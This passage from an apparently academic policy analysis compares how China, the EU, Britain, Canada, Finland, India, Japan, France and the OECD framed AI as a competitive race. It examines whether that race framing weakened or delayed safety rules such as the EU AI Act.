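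The detailed plan kept the general plan's provisions on testing. The ministry wanted a system of industry standards, a third-party platform for pilot testing, and evaluations of the reliability and safety of key products in place by 2020. The detailed plan reduced the provisions on law to a single clause about researching relevant policies and regulations, in a paragraph on creating a good environment for industry. An industry ministry cannot legislate on liability, so this reduction probably has more to do with which body wrote the plan than with pressure from competition.

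The fullest early discussion of safety is in a January 2018 white paper on standards by more than 30 academic and industry organisations, supervised by an electronics standards institute. In the excerpts in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), they point out that AI, unlike nuclear technology, needs no expensive infrastructure, so anyone with the skills can build a dangerous program and nobody can easily track its spread. They conclude that designers must align a system's goals with the interests of most people from the start. In one example, a university trains its admissions software on records biased against one sex, and the bias grows with each round of admissions. They also warn that officials may misuse citizens' data.

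The white paper presents competition as a reason to have standards, which it calls "a key point in industrial competition". It lists four benefits of standards: faster commercial use, better products, protection for users, and an open market in which big firms cannot lock customers in. A standards body could achieve three of the four without making anything safer. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) treats the white paper as part of a wider Chinese effort to shape how the world governs AI.

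In June 2019 an expert committee appointed by the Chinese government published eight governance principles, on subjects including fairness, privacy, controllability and shared responsibility. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the principles contains no race language. The committee wrote about the common destiny of humanity and international dialogue, and mentioned competition only between companies. But the principles set no deadlines, tests or penalties, and most of them describe what developers "should" do. A draft pledge from an industry alliance, in a second DigiChina *Translation* (2019) dated the same day, relied on self-discipline.

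The Chinese document with the least race language makes some of the weakest commitments, while the 2017 plan, which has the most, sets deadlines. If race language displaced firm commitments, we would expect the opposite. The type of document is enough to explain this, though, since statements of principles rarely contain deadlines in any country.

### China's binding rules

China adopted binding rules sooner than the plan required. From January 2020 online audio and video services had to label deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI). Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, gave users the right to switch off personalised recommendations. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, and rules on chatbots and other generative AI in August 2023. Even earlier, from May 2018, companies needed permission to test driverless cars on roads, which they could get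 only after closed-track trials and checks by a third-party laboratory. That year, American carmakers could choose whether to publish a safety assessment.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet, led work on most of the rules for online services and concentrated on services that can influence public opinion. The 2023 rules require a security assessment for a chatbot that can do so, but they do not cover a company that uses the same model only inside its own factory.

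Officials also clearly weakened the safety provisions of the chatbot rules between the draft of April 2023 and the final version that July. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, and set fines. The final version required effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline and the specific fines, and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. It also added a principle that gives equal weight to development and security. The changes were partly realistic, because no company can guarantee that a chatbot's answers are true. Competition is also a plausible influence, since American chatbots were well ahead at the time, although the final text does not name a foreign rival.

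A general AI law has made less progress. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025.

China's record refutes the strongest version of displacement, in which a government that talks constantly about winning ends up with few rules. It is also poor evidence of delay, except on the general law, because the main rules came before the 2025 deadline. The record fits a narrower claim, that China regulated first where the Communist Party had its own reasons to want control, much as the American armed forces kept tests for weapons they would have to rely on. The Party controlled information long before the AI race, so it would probably have written similar rules without one. A government with no such prior interest might behave differently.

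### The European Union's first promises

The European Commission's April 2018 communication, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, also combines competition with regulation. The Commission wanted a solid European framework "amid fierce global competition". It estimated private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. Its aims were to build up industry and research, prepare for changes in work, and ensure an ethical and legal framework.

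For the third aim, the Commission promised ethics guidelines by the end of 2018 and a report on gaps in safety and liability law by mid-2019. The guidelines came out in April 2019 and the report in February 2020. Both were months late, a short delay by the standards of EU policy.

### The red lines in the ethics guidelines

The Commission had a group of 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society draft the guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, described the drafting in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published the same week as the guidelines. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, had been asked to draw up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. They held several workshops, according to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, which is based on interviews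 with Metzinger and other members. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

Metzinger describes two rounds of objections. First the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, asked whether the group could remove the word "non-negotiable". Then many industry representatives, and members who wanted a "positive vision", insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. On 19 March 2019, three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) showed a slide at the European Parliament that read "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". The published guidelines have a section on "critical concerns" instead. By Metzinger's count, the group deleted three red lines and weakened the rest.

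Later EU documents restored some of what the group had removed.

| Red line that Metzinger names | Ethics guidelines, April 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens by the state | Allowed with a clear justification, if proportionate and fair | Prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, by companies as well as the state |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | A concern; support for the European Parliament's call for an international ban | Does not apply to military AI |
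| AI that people cannot understand or control | Human oversight and transparency among seven voluntary requirements | Human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems; evaluations compulsory for the most powerful models |

The ban on scoring returned quickly, in June 2019, when the same expert group published policy recommendations that included a ban on mass scoring of individuals. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported that the recommendations also called for regulation based on risk. The weapons line never returned, but that loss would have been hard to avoid in any binding text because the EU has little power over its members' armed forces.

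According to Metzinger, the people who asked for the deletions said the text should be more positive and did not cite competitiveness. Commercial worries may well have motivated the request, though, since the guidelines treat trust as a route to "responsible competitiveness" and the companies in the room had an obvious interest in avoiding prohibitions. In his slides, Metzinger made a competitive argument for common rules, quoting another EU advisory body's warning about "ethics shopping", in which AI development moves to regions with lower standards.

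Metzinger's own explanation is "ethics washing", the idea that industry cultivates ethical debate to delay effective regulation. This is close to Radu's finding that ethical principles took the place of rules, and it does not depend on competition with a foreign rival. However, the account comes from one side of the dispute. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment, but he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, so he is not an independent witness. In a passage reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best text in the world on the subject.

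### The facial recognition ban in the leaked draft

Ursula von der Leyen promised in July 2019, before she became Commission president, to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. On 19 February 2020, about three weeks before that deadline, the Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, in which it asked for opinions on future legislation. It proposed a law 14 months later.

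A month before the White Paper, the news site Euractiv published a leaked draft. The draft included a possible ban of three to five years on the use of facial recognition in public places by public authorities and companies, while experts worked out how to assess its effects. Research and security projects would have been exempt. The Commission left the ban out of the published White Paper. It noted that data protection law already restricted such uses and announced a broad debate on which circumstances, if any, could justify them.

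The leaked draft had already argued against the ban, so its removal was not a clean case of omission. The drafters wrote that such a far-reaching measure might hamper the development and uptake of the technology, and that they would rather enforce existing data protection law. Dropping the ban was therefore a smaller change than the headlines suggested. The drafters' concern about uptake may reflect a fear of losing ground to China or the United States, but they did not state one.

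The technology companies were divided. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, objected to a ban in January 2020, comparing it to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do, and mentioned the technology's use in finding missing children. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, said in the same week that a waiting period might be sensible. Some governments also had a direct interest. Germany's interior ministry had been planning automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports. The public record does not make clear whose view decided the matter, or whether the drafters needed persuading.

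The AI Act later banned part of what the leaked draft would have suspended, and its ban has no end date. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to search for victims of certain crimes, prevent a serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they generally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

Two months after the White Paper, in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background), expert group members Mark Coeckelbergh and Metzinger judged it a retreat overall and said the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. On regulation, however, the White Paper went well beyond the 2018 communication. It proposed compulsory requirements for high-risk AI, covering training data, records, accuracy and human oversight, with checks before sale. The race language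 barely changed. The communication had called for a framework "amid fierce global competition", and the White Paper called for one "against a background of fierce global competition". A drop in race language therefore does not explain the Commission's move from voluntary ethics towards law.

### From a race to develop AI to a race to regulate it

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group's work for the Commission, offered an explanation in a 2021 article, *From a 'race to AI' to a 'race to AI regulation'*. Countries compete for the benefits of AI. As the risks become more visible, the public calls for rules. Governments then compete to regulate first and have others follow their rules, because trust and legal certainty can help a country compete in AI.

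Smuha does not assume that this second race ends well, because governments can compete by loosening rules as well as by tightening them. She also asks when different rules are useful, since countries can learn from each other's experiments, and when common rules are better.

Her argument fits both cases and, unlike a simple theory of displacement, explains how race language and regulation could grow together. The State Council's drafters counted regulations among their rivals' tools, and Germany wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a mark of quality. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission still says the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

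A rule justified by competitiveness is secure only while policymakers believe it helps competitiveness. In 2020 the Commission could defend testing on the grounds that it would build trust and increase uptake of AI. If companies later persuade the Commission that testing slows uptake, the same justification becomes a reason to postpone the tests.

### The AI Act and the pressure to delay it

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets separate requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product. The requirements for these systems closely follow the White Paper.

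The EU nearly dropped its binding rules on general-purpose models because of concerns about competitiveness. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing these rules with codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising start-ups, feared rules that their American competitors could more easily afford. This explicit attempt to displace a safety provision for the sake of competition mostly failed, as negotiators kept the binding duties but applied the heaviest ones only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. President Macron complained afterwards that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

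Critics next targeted the timetable. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, criticised the burden of EU technology rules in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the timetable for two years. The Commission refused at first. In September Draghi asked for a pause in the rules for high-risk systems, and on 19 November the Commission proposed one.

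The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), opens by referring to a programme to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens. It then describes practical delays. Governments had been slow to designate the authorities and testing bodies that the AI Act relies on, and the technical standards were not ready. The Commission had asked two European standards organisations for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the organisations missed a deadline of April 2025 and then another in August.

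The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, approved the change in June 2026, and it became law in July. They altered the Commission's proposal in several places.

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the duties for high-risk systems | Tied to the availability of standards and other support | Fixed at December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
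| Registration of systems that their makers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Abolished | Kept, with less information |
| Staff training in AI | A task for the Commission and governments | Companies must take measures, but need not reach a set level |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No ban | Banned from December 2026 |

The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so the first group is delayed by 16 months and the second by 12. Unlike the expert group in 2019, the legislators added protections between drafts. The Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), gives the ban on "nudifier" apps the same prominence as the simplification.

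### Whether competitiveness caused the postponement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to problems with implementation. It says that late standards and late national authorities made the burden heavier than expected, and a later recital gives the same reasons for the new dates. Competitiveness is among the reasons given for a different measure, a request for standards that would let a company meet the AI Act and existing product law together. The standards organisations had missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed any change. Even a government with no interest in a race might hesitate to enforce requirements before anyone had settled how to test for them.

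But the EU could have dealt with late standards in other ways. The AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications when standards organisations fail to deliver. The Commission could also have started the duties on time and been lenient about fines in the first year. Instead it chose the delay that companies had asked for, as part of a wider programme of deregulation that the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* page justifies by the EU's long-term competitiveness. Late standards were the stated reason for the delay and could have caused one on their own. But the programme's stated aim of competitiveness probably influenced how long the delay was and which alternatives officials took seriously.

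The Commission did not publish an impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. It estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million, less than one euro per person in the EU, which is a small gain for a measure meant to make Europe more competitive. It did not estimate the harm that the postponed duties might have prevented, so the savings cannot be compared with that harm.

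The delay also amounts to an exemption for products launched between the original and new deadlines. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin may stay there without meeting them, and its maker may go on selling identical copies, as long as the design does not change significantly. Suppose a company launches diagnostic software in October 2027. Under the original timetable, the software would have had to meet the AI Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight from the first sale. Now the company can keep selling that version to hospitals even after the duties begin in August 2028. Medical device law still applies, but the AI Act's specific protections against biased data or unpredictable behaviour do not.

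Most of the duties that the EU postponed are ones a seller could advertise to customers, while it kept the dates for the prohibitions and for the duties on general-purpose models. This does not match the prediction that competition would protect product standards and neglect everything else. Until a recognised standard backs a certificate, a company bears the cost of compliance but gains little trust from it.

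Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act too demanding and the changes mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to buy time. By October 2026 the standards organisations had published one of the standards needed for the high-risk rules, covering quality management. If the rest are not ready by December 2027, the Commission will face the same choice again.

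## Documents that rejected or reshaped the race

The United States, China and the European Union could each hope to come first in some area of AI, even if only in writing rules. Several other governments, and a committee of the British Parliament, had less chance of doing so and more freedom to describe AI in other terms. A document resists the race if its drafters argue against the idea, leave it out, or pursue another goal instead, such as trust or inclusion. The absence of the word "race" is weak evidence on its own, because a ministry can plan against rivals without using it. The reasons drafters give for their measures are better evidence.

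Resistance and safety provisions also need separate checks. A government can disown the race and still commit itself to nothing.

### The House of Lords against the "arms race"

The House of Lords report *AI in the UK* makes the most direct argument against the race. Thirteen peers published it on 16 April 2018, shortly before the government's Sector Deal. They had visited Cambridge in November 2017, the month in which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper on the race narrative. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence warned them that countries in an AI arms race might disregard safety and ethics.

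The peers took up the warning. They called vague claims about Britain "leading" in AI "unrealistic and unhelpful", given how much the United States and China were spending. They wanted Britain to steer the technology "in a more co-operative direction".

British legislators had also heard the handicap argument well before Zuckerberg put it to the US Senate. Joseph Reger, a technology executive at Fujitsu, told them that AI "does not need regulation because it is a competitive race". The online grocer Ocado praised China's lighter legislation for speeding up experiments.

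The committee rejected the race but agreed with Reger on general AI legislation, which it called inappropriate "at this stage". Several witnesses doubted that one set of rules could fit every use of AI, and one predicted that companies would stop calling their software AI. Existing regulators already knew their sectors, and few of the witnesses who wanted new rules could tell the committee which ones. None of these reasons concerned foreign rivals, which counts against treating race language as the main cause of the absence of general AI laws.

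The peers did ask for several concrete things:

- a voluntary code for companies and public bodies, with an outside body to oversee it and withdraw approval from those that broke it
- advice from the National Audit Office on whether regulators had enough money
- clarity from the Law Commission on who is liable when AI causes harm
- a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common ethical framework

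One of the code's five principles was that nobody should give AI autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people.

A parliamentary committee cannot bind ministers, and the government met most of these requests late or not at all. The Lords returned to the subject in December 2020. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), they wanted the government to stop deciding what the ethics were and start putting them into practice. They asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to write national standards.

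In the UK's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers pointed to existing public-sector guidance and said they were still considering the Centre's future functions, but did not commit to the standards. The covering letter promised to retain "a global leadership position in AI", the kind of phrase the peers had objected to in 2018, but ministers did not use it to justify refusing anything. Brexit and the pandemic may also explain the delay.

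Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, almost four years after the peers' deadline. The summit focused on the risks of the most powerful models and did not produce the common ethical framework the peers had proposed.

### Canada's contest for researchers

Canada's strategy has a reputation for modesty, and it contains very little race language. In the Government of Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the finance minister speaks of sectors "where Canada will lead the way". A 2018 version of CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists four goals: more researchers and graduates, three connected research centres, a national research community, and global "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI.

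CIFAR justified the research chairs by citing growing "international competition for machine learning researchers". Canada had already lost some of them. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* describes how Google bought the start-up of the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton in 2013 and how other American companies then hired students and professors. University administrators and company executives responded by lobbying for public money. Canada's modest strategy was therefore about competing for researchers, one of the few parts of AI in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

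None of the four goals concerns safety, testing or regulation. The closest commitment was to fund working groups that would study AI's effects on society and advise policymakers. The international advisory committee did include Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology.

In the first phase of its strategy, from 2017 to 2022, Canada funded the chairs and institutes it had promised, according to the *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page of ISED, its industry department. Standards have since become one of the strategy's three pillars.

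Canada's firmest rule came from the Treasury Board, which manages the federal administration. Its 2019 directive requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them. A bill to regulate companies' high-impact AI followed in 2022, but it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

### Finland before and after 2019

Finland's first report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), uses race language rather than rejecting it. Its abstract says that "the race for the utilisation of artificial intelligence has started". The Finnish and Swedish abstracts also use words for a running race, so the wording did not originate in the English translation.

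Finland wanted to lead in applying AI, a goal many countries can achieve together. Its strategy still referred to winners and used consultants' projections to show the economic harm of falling behind. If Finland "put the brakes on", its economy would grow by 0.8% a year until 2030 and net employment would fall by 0.5%. If it used AI to create new business, GDP per person would grow by 3% a year and net employment would be up to 5% higher.

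The report also contains one of the plainest examples in any strategy of subordinating data protection to business. It called for a law to make data available, based on the data's importance to business and "not on data protection first". The EU's data protection regulation, due to apply from May 2018, would have left little room for such a law. The report also proposed areas for AI trials with fast licensing, meant to speed up products. It put ethics and security in a list of follow-up questions. On ethics, the ministry promised a public discussion, reports as needed and encouragement for research.

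Finland, with five and a half million people, could not have expected to lead the world in AI, so it is close to the test case described earlier, a country that uses race language without a realistic chance of first place. Its report uses that language and lacks the safety rules, as we would expect if race language displaces them. But the sentence on data has another good explanation. Kimmo Alkio of Tieto, a Finnish IT services company, chaired the sub-group on data, and a Tieto executive had reasons to want open data whether or not other countries were racing.

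Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment produced its programme's final report, *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence*, in June 2019. The ministry and the programme chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, were the same as in 2017, which makes the two reports useful to compare. The final report's abstract, preface and main proposals no longer mention a race, although they still call for Finland to be a leader. The eight actions of 2017 became eleven, with new ones on work, "trust-based, human-centric" AI and security. The passage on data now calls for clear rules from the perspective of companies, society and users.

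Less race language came with more attention to ethics, but hardly with firmer rules. The ministry's two ethics measures for the following year were to encourage self-regulation and to apply ethical principles through AuroraAI, a project to connect public services that ran until 2022. An obvious alternative explanation for the change of tone is that Ala-Pietilä had spent the previous year chairing the EU group that wrote the ethics guidelines.

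### India and Japan

India redirected the race towards inclusion. The June 2018 discussion paper from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, used the slogan "AI for All" and concentrated on healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport. It presented India as a future "AI Garage" for 40% of the world, on the reasoning that a system built for a rural Indian clinic would also suit clinics in other developing countries. The paper still expressed hope that India would be among the leaders in AI, but it measured success by how many people the technology served.

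The paper is more specific about law than most strategies of its time. It supported a data protection law, sector-specific rules and ethics councils at research centres. On liability, it discussed holding developers responsible for negligence, while protecting those who had taken proper steps to design, test and monitor their products. Such a rule would encourage testing but not require it, and a patient harmed by faulty software would have to show that the developer had been careless.

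India passed a data protection law in 2023 and issued the detailed rules in 2025. NITI Aayog published principles for responsible AI in 2021, but the paper's ideas on liability, which were only a basis for discussion, did not become law.

Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, published in March 2019, almost completely omits the race. The government council behind it started from human dignity, diversity and sustainability, and set out seven principles, including privacy, security, fairness and innovation. Rivalry appears only in the principle on fair competition, which says that if one country comes to hold most AI resources, it must not use that position to collect data unfairly or infringe other countries' sovereignty. This suggests Japan was worried about another country dominating AI.

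Japan's principles contain no tests, deadlines or penalties. The AI strategy it adopted three months later made industrial competitiveness one of its objectives, so the government put ethics and rivalry in separate documents, much as China did. Later guidelines for business turned the principles into more detailed advice. A 2025 law on AI promotes research and use and lets the government investigate harmful cases, but it sets no fines.

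### The OECD and G20 principles

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed a version drawn from them at a ministerial meeting in Japan the next month. Neither text describes a race. The United States signed up to the OECD principles three months after an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI, and the G20 version also needed the agreement of China and Russia. Negotiators could hardly name a winner in a text that all the contestants had to accept, so the lack of race language is weak evidence of what the signatories thought.

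Under the safety provision, AI systems should work properly throughout their life, even under foreseeable misuse, and should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". Developers and operators should keep records that let others trace how a system reached a result, and should manage risks at every stage. Governments should consider controlled environments for testing. No one enforces these provisions. The G20 was more cautious than the OECD, since its ministers supported the principles for developers and users but only took note of the recommendations to governments.

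The principles have had some legal effect, since the EU's AI Act defines an AI system in terms close to the OECD's revised 2023 definition. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that might cause undue harm.

### Less race language, few firm provisions

| Document | Treatment of the race | Firmest provision | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
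| Canada, 2017 | Mostly omitted; competition for researchers | Working groups on AI and society | Funded; standards added in a later phase |
| Finland, 2017 | Used in the abstract | Trial areas with fast licensing | Continued as support for test sites |
| House of Lords, 2018 | Rejected | Voluntary code with outside oversight | Government did not adopt it |
| India, 2018 | Redirected to inclusion | Data protection law | Passed in 2023 |
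| Japan, 2019 | Omitted | Non-binding principles on security and privacy | Guidelines for business |
| OECD and G20, 2019 | Omitted | Non-binding principle on safety throughout a system's life | Revised in 2024 |
| Finland, 2019 | "Race" dropped, leadership kept | Encouragement of self-regulation | Depended on companies |

In this group, the documents without race language do not contain more safety provisions than the others, and none of them put a binding duty on an AI company. China's 2017 plan, though full of competitive language, promised a platform for certifying the security of AI products and a first set of AI laws by 2025. The US Defense Department named its rivals and also required testing throughout an AI system's life.

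This does not mean that race language produces provisions. The Chinese plan was a programme of government work, while four of the seven documents in the table are statements of principle, committee advice or a discussion paper, which seldom contain deadlines. Race language is also more common in documents that come with funding and responsible ministries, because officials use it to justify spending. A fair comparison would match documents by type, but there are too few here to do that.

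Comparing one country's documents over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different countries. Finland used less race language in 2019 than in 2017, and Japan's 2019 principles don't contain the talk of leading the world that Blackman found in its 2017 documents. In both countries, the later documents gave more space to ethics but no more to binding rules. If race language had been holding back binding rules, its decline should have made more difference, although two years is a short time to write a law.

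### France, with a humanist report and a competitive president

France belongs in both groups. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, delivered the report behind the national strategy in March 2018, and President Macron announced the strategy that month in a speech at the Collège de France.

Villani's proposals on testing went further than those in most strategies. He wanted a body of certified public experts who could audit algorithms and databases and test them by whatever means they needed, for instance during a court case. He also wanted developers to assess the risk of discrimination, and an ethics committee open to the public. As Bareis and Katzenbach show, his report also urges France to use its "comparative advantages" to strengthen the French and European AI industry. In economics, that term usually describes why countries gain by specialising and trading, so it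 fits badly with a race that only one country can win.

Macron's speech was more urgent. He gave rivalry as the reason for France to move quickly towards a humanist programme. In Bareis and Katzenbach's translation, he said that the revolution "is happening today" and offered to build "the true renaissance that Europe needs". He also warned of an "Orwellian syndrome", in which technology turns from an instrument of freedom into a means of control. He promised about €1.5 billion, said the state would publish the code of its own algorithms, and proposed an international panel of experts on AI.

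Some of these proposals were carried out. France created a pilot committee on digital ethics in 2019. In 2020 it set up a small team of data scientists to help regulators examine online platforms, a modest version of the auditors Villani proposed. The panel of experts became the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada launched with other governments in 2020.

CSET's *Mainframes* nevertheless lists the French government among the main foreign users of race language to urge action. The paper coded press articles, mostly from Reuters, and not the strategies, which addressed a different audience. French ministers were trying to attract researchers and investors, so they had good reason to tell a foreign news agency that France must catch up, and a reporter would probably have quoted that before the proposal for certified auditors. The total was also small, so a few launches and ministerial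 interviews could have put France on the list.

### The critics in their own terms

Several analysts attacked the idea of a race while governments were still writing their strategies, though their objections differed.

In *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, published in Defense One in April 2018, Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, disputed the description of AI development as an arms race. She pointed out that AI is neither a weapon nor a single technology, and that researchers and companies cooperate across borders. She did not deny that the United States, China and Russia were competing to use AI in war. She doubted that a ban on autonomous weapons would work, and suggested that the major militaries agree on testing standards and fail-safes to keep systems under control. She cited a Cold War precedent, in which the United States developed locks that prevent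 the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and later shared the technology.

Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding, in *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (2018), objected to zero-sum thinking about the United States and China. They argued that the two countries' AI sectors depend on each other's researchers, publications and investment, so a policy designed to hurt one can easily hurt both. Heather Roff, in *The frame problem* (2019), argued that governments and companies were competing over a broad technology with mostly civilian uses, and that calling this an arms race was inaccurate and could make conflict more likely.

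Paul Scharre was more concerned with the effects of believing in a race. In an essay also published by CNAS, he wrote that countries that rush "risk endangering themselves just as much as their opponents". In a 2021 article he accepted that military spending on AI was too small to meet the usual definition of an arms race, but he still feared that militaries would shorten testing to field systems first. Of these arguments, Scharre's comes closest to describing what race language displaced, though it concerns weapons more than hospital software.

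In *Why working together is the only way to reap the benefits of AI*, Esposito and Tse accepted much of the race's logic. They thought it "seems accurate" that the first country to finish would capture most of AI's value, but they doubted that national programmes were a wise response, because data flows across borders and every programme was bidding for the same few experts.

Later critics objected to comparisons with the space race, saying they present technology as zero-sum, put pressure on governments to regulate less and put high technology ahead of social problems. Verity Harding, formerly DeepMind's head of policy, instead sees the space race as evidence that diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into a system of rules, Computer Weekly reports. The history partly supports her, since the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before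 the first Moon landing.

### Whether small states could afford to disclaim the race

The rivalry was real, and most critics of race language had said so themselves. Kania's article opens with military competition among great powers, and Scharre's fear makes sense only if countries are competing. Pointing to the rivalry rebuts anyone who treats the race as pure rhetoric, but it doesn't settle whether race language made officials more careless than the actual competition required.

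Small and middle-sized states arguably gave up little by disclaiming a race they were never going to win, and they had good reason to want a different framing. The House of Lords more or less admitted this, since its main reason for dropping claims to lead was the size of American and Chinese investment. Jérôme Pesenti had told the committee that Britain "is not going to be the best at everything in AI". Years later, in evidence published by UK Parliament, Professor Neil Lawrence told MPs that the race narrative was "extremely dangerous for the UK" because it implies a single winner and many losers.

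This explains why some states disclaimed the race, but it does not show that they were wrong to do so. It also does not account for the many small countries that kept race language. Finland wrote of a race in 2017, the Belgian strategy warned of falling behind, and South Korea aimed for the global top four.

A country may reject the idea of a race when it has nothing to lose by doing so, then change its position once it has a company that could compete. In 2018 France called its programme "AI for Humanity". Five years later, with the French AI company Mistral to protect, it was among the governments that tried to weaken the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

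### Ethical leadership as a kind of race

Many of the documents that avoid a race to build AI still call for their country to be first in ethics. The House of Lords committee that found claims to lead in AI "unrealistic and unhelpful" wanted Britain to be "a pioneer in ethical AI" on the next page of its report. Its chairman, Tim Clement-Jones, said in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) that the country could "lead the international community". Canada wanted global thought leadership, and a 2017 Finnish document put Finland "in the driver's seat" for a European agenda.

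On a strict reading, this is race language because it presents countries as leaders and followers. The peers also assessed potential rivals, and thought the United States was unlikely to take the role and that China showed few signs of wanting to limit the state's use of AI. Matt Hancock, then the minister for digital policy, had described the opportunity to them in market terms, as "gaps across the world that no one has yet filled".

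However, "lead" can also mean to guide. If Germany had copied the Lords' code, the peers would have counted that as a success, whereas a country that wants the most advanced chips loses something when a rival gets them. Many countries can adopt the same good rule, so ethical leadership is zero-sum only in the credit for being first.

Competing for credit may well favour measures that a government can deliver within months and that foreign governments will notice, such as publishing principles, opening an advisory centre or hosting a summit. Inspectors and court cases cost more and attract little attention abroad. Britain's record partly fits this pattern. It held the summit, and ministers said in a statement published by UK Parliament (2023) that the event had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". The overseen code and the national standards, which would have bound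 British organisations more closely, did not appear.

But the summit also led to the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and has far more technical capacity than anything the Lords proposed in 2018. The government funded this testing partly because it wanted prestige, although the institute relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily.

In February 2025 Britain declined to sign the leaders' declaration at the Paris AI summit. A minister, Twycross (2025), later said that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance".
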